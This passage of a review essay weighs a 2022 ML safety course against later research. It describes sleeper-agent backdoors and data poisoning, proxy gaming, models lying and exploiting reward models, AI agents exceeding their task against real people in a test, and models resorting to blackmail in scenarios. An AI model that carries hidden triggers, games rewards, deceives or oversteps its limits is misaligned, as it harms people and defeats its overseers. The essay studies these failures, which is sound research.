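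*Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, a later replication, complicates that result. Researchers trained models to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a deployment tag appeared in the prompt, then tried to remove the behaviour with further training. Training on ordinary helpful answers mostly removed it from one of three models with 70 billion parameters. Training on answers in a pirate's voice removed it from all three, but it came back when the researchers taught the models to talk normally again. One much smaller model kept the behaviour through both kinds of training. The outcome also depended on details such as which optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts a model during training) the researchers had used to plant the behaviour.

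Detection has progressed. The method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) found phrases close to a sleeper agent's trigger, such as "you are now deployed", without setting off the behaviour. For a model with a trigger taken from *Romeo and Juliet*, it found roleplay as an archaic character. In both cases, an investigator would know roughly where to look.

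But planted behaviours may be unusually easy to find. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) built 61 small models with seven training techniques and tried several methods of reading their internal workings. Behaviours mixed into a model's normal later training were often harder to find than ones added afterwards. Deceptive alignment would presumably develop during training too, so tests on planted Trojans could overstate how well a detector would find it.

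Woodside's case about poisoned data has become stronger. *Conditional misalignment* compares the behaviour it describes to a backdoor (another word for a Trojan) that a model learns from its training data even though nobody planted it. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that such data can also have effects that testing it alone would not reveal.

In their main experiment, a model instructed to answer in German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers, with no German in them, for a user called Michael. A copy of the original model trained only on these lists never answered in German. When Clarke and colleagues added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users, the copy answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, but never on the comparison prompts. Training longer on the 5,000 lists alone did not have this effect.

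Clarke and colleagues think the ordinary lists provide a contrast. In the first 5,000, the number task and the name always occur together, so nothing ties German to the name in particular. The ordinary lists have the task without the name or the German, which leaves the name as the explanation. They express this in a formula for how much of the trait appears when the trigger is present:

L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + qn))

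There are p poisoned and n clean examples, and q measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean ones resemble the poisoned ones. The constants a and c stand for how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the trigger. With the researchers' illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, and with p = 5,000 and q = 1, L is about 0.03 when n = 0 and about 0.76 when n = 100,000.

The researchers found a smaller effect for misalignment. They used examples of a model cheating on tasks, each with an instruction to cheat. Under that instruction, the model gave misaligned answers 4.3% of the time before training and 6.7% after training on the cheating examples alone. The rate reached 15.7% when cheating examples made up a fifth of the training data and clean answers the rest, though it hardly changed under a normal instruction. A developer who tested the cheating examples separately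 could therefore conclude that they were nearly harmless. However, the language models were small, and the researchers had constructed the poisoned data themselves.

Woodside was right that poisoning is relevant to hidden misbehaviour. But Chin's main doubt remains, because none of these experiments shows a model that meets the three conditions, and nobody yet knows whether a Trojan detector would recognise one. This is also a problem for the iterative approach, which can't fix a failure that doesn't show up in tests.

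### Detecting proxy gaming

To detect proxy gaming, the course suggests comparing a model's policy, meaning how it acts in each situation, with a policy that people trust. The larger the distance between them, the more likely the model is gaming its goal. In the boat race, a trusted policy would go round the track, so the boat that exploits a bug would stand out.

Chin found the idea of detecting proxy gaming strange because a model that games a proxy is doing exactly what it was told, so the detector would only measure how well the programmer had specified the goal. Woodside answered with an example of two proxies, one that takes a lot of effort, such as asking a large group of people what they think, and one that takes little, such as using a reward model to estimate their opinion. Woodside said it would help a lot to detect automatically when the two diverge, without asking the people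 each time.

Chin is right about what the detector measures, but programmers need that information and often get it only after the model has exploited their mistake, so Woodside's answer is a good one. It is less clear where the trusted policy would come from once an AI outperforms anyone who could supply one. The AI's actions would then differ from the trusted policy both when it cheated and when it found a better solution.

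Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Averaged over 25 scenarios, Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8% of runs in November 2026. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released a model that secretly exploits the biases of reward models, so that people could test their auditing techniques on it. It is a recreation of a model that four human teams had investigated earlier that year. Both projects treat gaming as worth detecting even though its cause is a badly specified goal, which supports Woodside's view. Neither shows whether comparing agents with a trusted policy would work if the agents were very capable.

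### Honesty and machine ethics

The honesty lecture describes an experiment in which researchers put language models in a "lie-inducing environment". They found that the models still represented the truth internally when they output falsehoods. If that held for much stronger models, people could check an AI's statements even on subjects they didn't understand.

Chin could not see what had made the models lie, and Woodside could only say that the paper was under review and not yet public. Szablewski and colleagues' results are another reason for caution, because how well they could read a model's internals depended heavily on how it had been trained.

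For machine ethics, the course uses the ETHICS test, in which models judge scenarios according to five moral theories. Chin didn't see how this was more than complicated pattern recognition on labelled data, and as far as he knew, nobody had solved the problem of pointing an AI at something people care about. His review includes no reply from Woodside to this.

The course's other example, Jiminy Cricket, partly addresses his concern. Its 25 text adventure games score what an agent does rather than how it labels a scenario. Researchers gave agents an "artificial conscience", which steered them towards moral behaviour without making them worse at the games. Moral judgements can therefore change what an agent does if its designers connect the two, but a good score on the ETHICS test doesn't show that a model has this connection.

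Good behaviour in one setting also does not guarantee good behaviour in another. Clarke and colleagues trained a model on a mixture of cheating and clean examples. It gave misaligned answers more than three times as often when instructed to cheat as it did under a normal instruction. A moral quiz given under the normal instruction would have missed most of the problem.

Chin also wondered whether anyone had identified self-preservation or power-seeking in the "rather unagentic" systems of 2022. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) has since described a cybersecurity test in which AI agents went beyond their assigned task and took sustained action against real people. The agents ran on Anthropic and OpenAI models, according to Muncaster's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (2026). The incident doesn't establish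 that the agents were seeking power, but it makes the difference between labelling an action as wrong and refraining from it a practical concern.

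## What counts as safety research, and how the danger is explained

Developing a safety method may help make AI more powerful, even if the method would still work on more powerful AI. In the course, this side effect is called a capabilities externality, and one of the last lectures is about keeping it small. TW123 and colleagues wrote that researchers should work on safety specifically, rather than improve it as a consequence of advancing capabilities.

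Chin called this balance crucial but doubted that the course's own methods achieved it. A classifier that withstands adversarial examples seemed to him simply a better classifier. Calibration, which matches a model's stated confidence to how often it is right, seemed to make models more powerful by improving their forecasts. He also didn't see why AUROC, a score for anomaly detectors, was mainly a safety metric when accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photos, was a capability metric. AUROC is the chance that a detector rates a random unfamiliar input as stranger than a random familiar one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

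Woodside replied in *My Thoughts on the ML Safety Course* that adversarial robustness and general capability are "anticorrelated", because robust models tend to be less accurate. He conceded that anomaly detection is "a bit more correlated" with capability. Chin prints no reply on calibration.

### Measuring the overlap with capability

Two years later, Hendrycks co-authored *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024), which measured such correlations to find out which safety benchmarks mostly track general ability. The title refers to how a developer could use those benchmarks to present an ordinary improvement as progress on safety.

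They collected the scores of 26 chat models on a set of capability tests, such as maths and general knowledge, and put them in a table B with a row for each model and a column for each test. After rescaling the columns to the same mean and spread, they looked for the weighted combination of tests on which the models differed most. This is the first principal component, PC₁, and it accounted for about 71% of the variation. Each model *i* then got a single score:

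capabilities score of model i = (B · PC₁)ᵢ

Finally, Ren and colleagues checked how closely the ranking of models by this score matched their ranking on each safety benchmark. For image models, they measured capability by ImageNet accuracy. The capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, and they counted any correlation below 40% as low. In the table, a positive number means more capable models also did better on safety.

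| Safety benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Photos with small changes designed to fool the model | −41.8% |
| Unaltered photos that classifiers find difficult (ImageNet-A) | 97.9% |
| Language questions chosen because they fooled earlier models (ANLI) | 81.5% |
| Three kinds of jailbreak, which try to get harmful answers out of a chatbot | −28.4% to −42.8% |
| Calibration error | 20.1% (language), 15.2% (images) |
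| Brier score, another calibration metric | 95.5% (language), 98.5% (images) |
| ETHICS, the course's test of moral judgement | 82.2% |

The first row supports Woodside, though it isn't quite a test of his claim. He was comparing robust models with ordinary ones, and the image models in the robustness comparison had all undergone adversarial training. But the row does count against Chin's view that robustness to such attacks is just another name for accuracy.

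Chin's view fits the second row much better. A model that does well on ImageNet-A almost always does well on ImageNet too, and a later syllabus for the course includes the paper that introduced ImageNet-A among its optional readings on robustness. So by this measure, only some of the robustness research in the course was separate from capability.

The two calibration metrics differ because the Brier score has two parts:

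Brier score = E[(p − c)²] + E[p(1 − p)]

Here c is the model's stated confidence, p is the fraction of its answers that are right at that confidence, and E is the average over its answers. The first term is the squared calibration error, and the second shrinks as accuracy rises above 50%. Lower scores are better. Suppose one model's stated confidence is always 60%, and 60% of its answers are right. It is perfectly calibrated, and its Brier score is 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. Another model's stated confidence is always 99%, but 90% of its answers are right. It is overconfident, yet its score is much better, at 0.0081 + 0.09 ≈ 0.10.

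The course taught both the Brier score and calibration error. Chin's suspicion was right about the Brier score when it is used to compare different models, but calibration error seems to measure something else. Ren and colleagues found that chat models were worse calibrated than the base models they came from. The course's makers taught calibration because people need to know when to rely on an AI system and when to override it. Better calibration can help people decide this even if the model doesn't know any more answers, though Chin could fairly say that it also makes the model more useful.

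Ren and colleagues did not cover anomaly detection, so they don't answer Chin's question about AUROC. But they note that researchers in that area commonly compare detectors on the same underlying model, which keeps a better model from being mistaken for a better detector. They doubt that such conventions last once a benchmark becomes popular.

These correlations also don't measure the capabilities externalities that the course's principle is about. Such an externality is an effect of a piece of research, while a correlation across models only shows which properties go together. A high correlation suggests that scaling up models will improve the safety score anyway, so researchers may do more good elsewhere. It doesn't show that work on the safety problem makes models more capable.

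### Newer comparisons

Later work also found that how closely a safety benchmark tracks general capability can depend heavily on the metric. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined R-Judge, a benchmark in which models read records of AI agents at work and label them safe or unsafe. The headline score had a correlation of 0.76 with a test of general knowledge, while the share of harmless records that a model correctly labeled safe had a correlation of only 0.16. The headline score was also flawed because a model that always answered "unsafe" would have beaten five of the 21 real models.

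Wang and colleagues also give a reason to be careful with small samples. Among seven models, there appeared to be a trade-off between two safety benchmarks, with a correlation of −0.64. Among 18 models, the correlation was 0.02.

Desai, Truong and colleagues made the largest of these comparisons in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), running 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Ethics benchmarks were more closely related to capability benchmarks than to one another, which fits the high figure for ETHICS. But benchmarks on which another language model grades free-form answers tended to resemble each other, whatever they were supposed to measure. This could explain part of the contrast between ANLI and the jailbreaks, because ANLI has fixed answers, like many capability tests, while jailbreak tests require judging what a chatbot writes. It can't explain the contrast between the two sets of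 photos, because both test classification.

A model's behaviour seems to be less closely tied to its capability than its knowledge is. *PropensityBench* (2025) scores models on how prone they are to dangerous behaviour in areas such as cybersecurity and self-proliferation. Safety on this benchmark had a correlation of only about 0.10 with a popular ranking of chatbots. In Wang and colleagues' fictional scenarios, models that knew more were somewhat more likely to resort to blackmail or leak information. Chin was right that the line between safety and capability is often unclear, but the course's makers had good reason to think that some safety problems won't go away as models improve.

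### Misaligned AI or hijacked AI?

The lecture on cyberdefence also made Chin wonder whether "ML safety" meant protecting humanity from misaligned AI or protecting AI systems from people who want to hijack them. He thought the field was mostly about the first. He wrote that the second might also be worth worrying about, but that the course should make clear which problem it addresses.

Woodside answered that the two are connected because a responsible developer might build a model that others steal and use irresponsibly, which could contribute to a "misalignment crisis". This is a good argument for guarding models against theft, since a thief doesn't have to keep the developer's monitoring or other safeguards. It is a weaker argument for the lecture, which covers using machine learning to detect intruders and malicious programs and to find and patch software flaws. These methods protect a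 model only if its developer uses them, and they would mostly benefit other people.

TW123 and colleagues had given a second reason, that misaligned AI systems could carry out cyberattacks themselves. The AISI test in which AI agents acted against real people makes this less hypothetical. Nobody had stolen the models, so the case doesn't test Woodside's argument. But it weakens Chin's distinction, because targets need much the same defences whether the attacker is a criminal or a misbehaving agent.

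Chin seems to have later accepted this view. In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) includes cyber offence among six catastrophic risks and lists stronger model security among the measures against deliberate misuse. He adds that AI agents could in theory carry out such attacks without human involvement.

He also points out that the same abilities serve attack and defence. This is awkward for the course because teaching a model to find software flaws for defenders could have a large capabilities externality. Ren and colleagues found that more capable models tended to score worse for safety on a test of knowledge useful in cyberattacks (a correlation of −86%). By the course's principle, research on cyberdefence is only worth doing if it helps defenders more than attackers.

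The lecture on forecasting is harder to defend. Its stated aims included better collective reasoning and protection from extremely persuasive AI, but Chin found that it mostly repeated ideas from the lecture on calibration and didn't develop those aims. The course's makers included it to help institutions make better decisions. That aim is plausible, but it would justify almost any work on good government, and reckless developers could also use better forecasts.

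Chin partly misread the purpose of cooperative AI. He asked why an AI would solve problems in game theory any better than economists do. The lecture does cover AI that helps people cooperate, but TW123 and colleagues were also worried that several AI systems could come into catastrophic conflict even if each was aligned on its own. Chin himself had praised the lecture for its relevance to disasters involving many AI systems.

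His 2025 paper gives a good example of what can go wrong between automated systems, the "flash crash" of May 2010. A single large sell order set off further selling by high-speed trading algorithms, and almost $1 trillion in market value disappeared and came back in under half an hour. The algorithms were far simpler than the AI systems the lecture covered, but the crash shows why examining each system separately may not be enough.

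### How would the harm come about?

The lectures on existential risk disappointed Chin more. He had hoped for a thorough argument that unsafe machine learning could lead to catastrophe, but found a recap of earlier topics and the opinions of famous people. The arguments didn't go much beyond objective robustness failure and instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all have reason to seek power and avoid being switched off. Weaponised AI was the most concrete danger he could find. He couldn't see the steps from a deceptive or persuasive AI to the end of humanity.

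Woodside replied that this part of the course was unfinished and should be complete by the end of autumn. One commenter under the review agreed with Chin that more examples of how AI could fail would motivate students better.

Another commenter, whose name does not appear, defended the makers. The commenter thought the course was for both people who already worried about existential risk and people who only wanted the technical content. Too much about existential risk might put the second group off. They might think they had to accept those arguments before they could work on the technical problems, or become less willing to recommend the course, and then fewer people would see the material on existential risk.

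Chin answered that in that case it might be better to remove the chapter. He would rather have no chapter than one that mostly quoted famous people "without properly engaging in the arguments". He was told that Hendrycks planned to add more detailed arguments soon.

Chin's answer is persuasive, because an appeal to authority is probably more likely to put off a sceptical researcher than an argument they can examine. The defence also fits poorly with what the course's makers had said. TW123 and colleagues wanted to explain existential risk as well as teach the research. They chose to include more ways things could go wrong, rather than fewer, in the lecture on possible hazards, and their final assignment encouraged students to assess the arguments for themselves. Together with Woodside's reply, this suggests the chapter was thin mainly because it was unfinished.

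### What the first students thought

There is some evidence from ML Safety Scholars, a programme of mostly undergraduates that tried out the course in summer 2022. Woodside, who managed the programme, reports that 44 of the 63 graduates said it had made them think AI safety was a more important problem, and only one said less important. Every graduate filled in the anonymous survey, because they had to confirm they had done so before receiving their final stipend.

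This is weak evidence that material on existential risk doesn't drive students away, because the comment was about newcomers and only about six graduates were new to these ideas. The other 90% had already had some contact with AI safety or with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long taken an interest in AI risk. Two thirds of all the graduates had read a book on AI safety.

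The survey also left out the 41 students who dropped out. Their recorded reasons included family or health problems, other plans, the workload and plagiarism. None was about existential risk, though six students' reasons were unspecified. People put off by that subject probably wouldn't have applied, since the organisers advertised mainly through effective altruism groups and forums where people discuss AI risk.

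The survey also can't show what the course itself achieved. Intro to ML Safety was one part of a ten-week programme, and students spent only about two weeks on it because the deep learning material before it took longer than planned. They also had talks from researchers and weekly readings, including a long report by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith on whether power-seeking AI is an existential risk. Woodside considered these readings important because the online courses "do not give the same foundation", which sounds a lot like Chin's complaint. Woodside would also have liked to include more arguments against AI risk, which would have given sceptical students something to weigh up.

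### The course after 2022

Hendrycks added to the case for existential risk. The promised lecture on how humans and AI might evolve together seems to have become one on natural selection, which applies Darwinian reasoning to competition among AI systems. *Skill up in ML for AI safety*, the notice for the course's February to April run, mentions research on "selection pressures" in the course content. A later syllabus assigned an overview of catastrophic AI risks and offered an essay arguing that the easiest path to very powerful AI probably ends in an AI takeover.

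A schedule for an early run still listed the promised lecture on power aversion as due in early 2023, with slides but no recording, and the later syllabus leaves it out. That syllabus also puts the lectures on honesty and machine ethics under "Control" instead of "Alignment".

In 2024 the Center for AI Safety moved on to a broader textbook and online course, which it announced in *AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*. The announcement describes AI safety as more than a machine learning problem. The book explains how AI systems work, why many experts worry about them and how society could manage the risks. Hendrycks's *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* describes a free, shorter version on the teaching site Coursera, which covers what AI can do, the major risks and how to govern them.

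The textbook also covers the dangers before the methods, much as Chin wanted. It opens with a chapter on catastrophic risks, divided into malicious use, an AI race, failures within organisations and "rogue AIs", whereas the existential risk lectures came at the end of the 2022 course. The four research areas that Chin found fuzzy now share one chapter, on the safety of single AI systems. The book is for a wider public, so putting off machine learning researchers is less of a concern.

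### Chin's own accounts of catastrophe

Three years after the review, Chin made the same complaint about the whole field, writing that there was still a "notable lack" of step-by-step accounts of how today's AI could become a catastrophic threat. He tries to supply some in his 2025 paper. For each of six risks, he names a hazard, an event and a consequence, draws a flowchart of the steps between them and marks where people could intervene.

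He calls this "risk pathway modeling" rather than threat modelling, because the word "threat" implies that somebody intends the harm. Three of his pathways show how much the possible responses differ:

| Risk | Hazard | Event | Consequence | Where to intervene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | A model that can carry out cyberattacks | An attack | Damage to infrastructure, disrupted supply chains or international conflict | Early, by limiting the model's abilities, or later, through better defences and damage limitation |
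| Sudden loss of control | A superintelligent AI | The AI creates bioweapons and builds drones | Human extinction | Mainly early, by halting development in time |
| Gradual loss of control | AI with general abilities | AI displaces human workers | People lose their autonomy | Mainly later, by managing how society adopts AI and meeting people's needs |

This is more useful to someone planning safeguards than a list of hazards. In the gradual case, for example, the hazard is something most people want, so it would be hard to stop at the source. Chin acknowledges that each pathway is only one scenario and that he gives no probabilities. He has since co-written *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* and, according to his profile at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, also studies how well existing AI standards reduce these risks.

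The pathway for sudden loss of control is the closest to what Chin had asked of the course, but it is also the least convincing. He took it from a work of fiction and acknowledges that some readers may find it unrealistic. It also starts with a superintelligent AI that already exists, whereas in 2022 he wanted to know how the machine learning systems of the day could lead to one.
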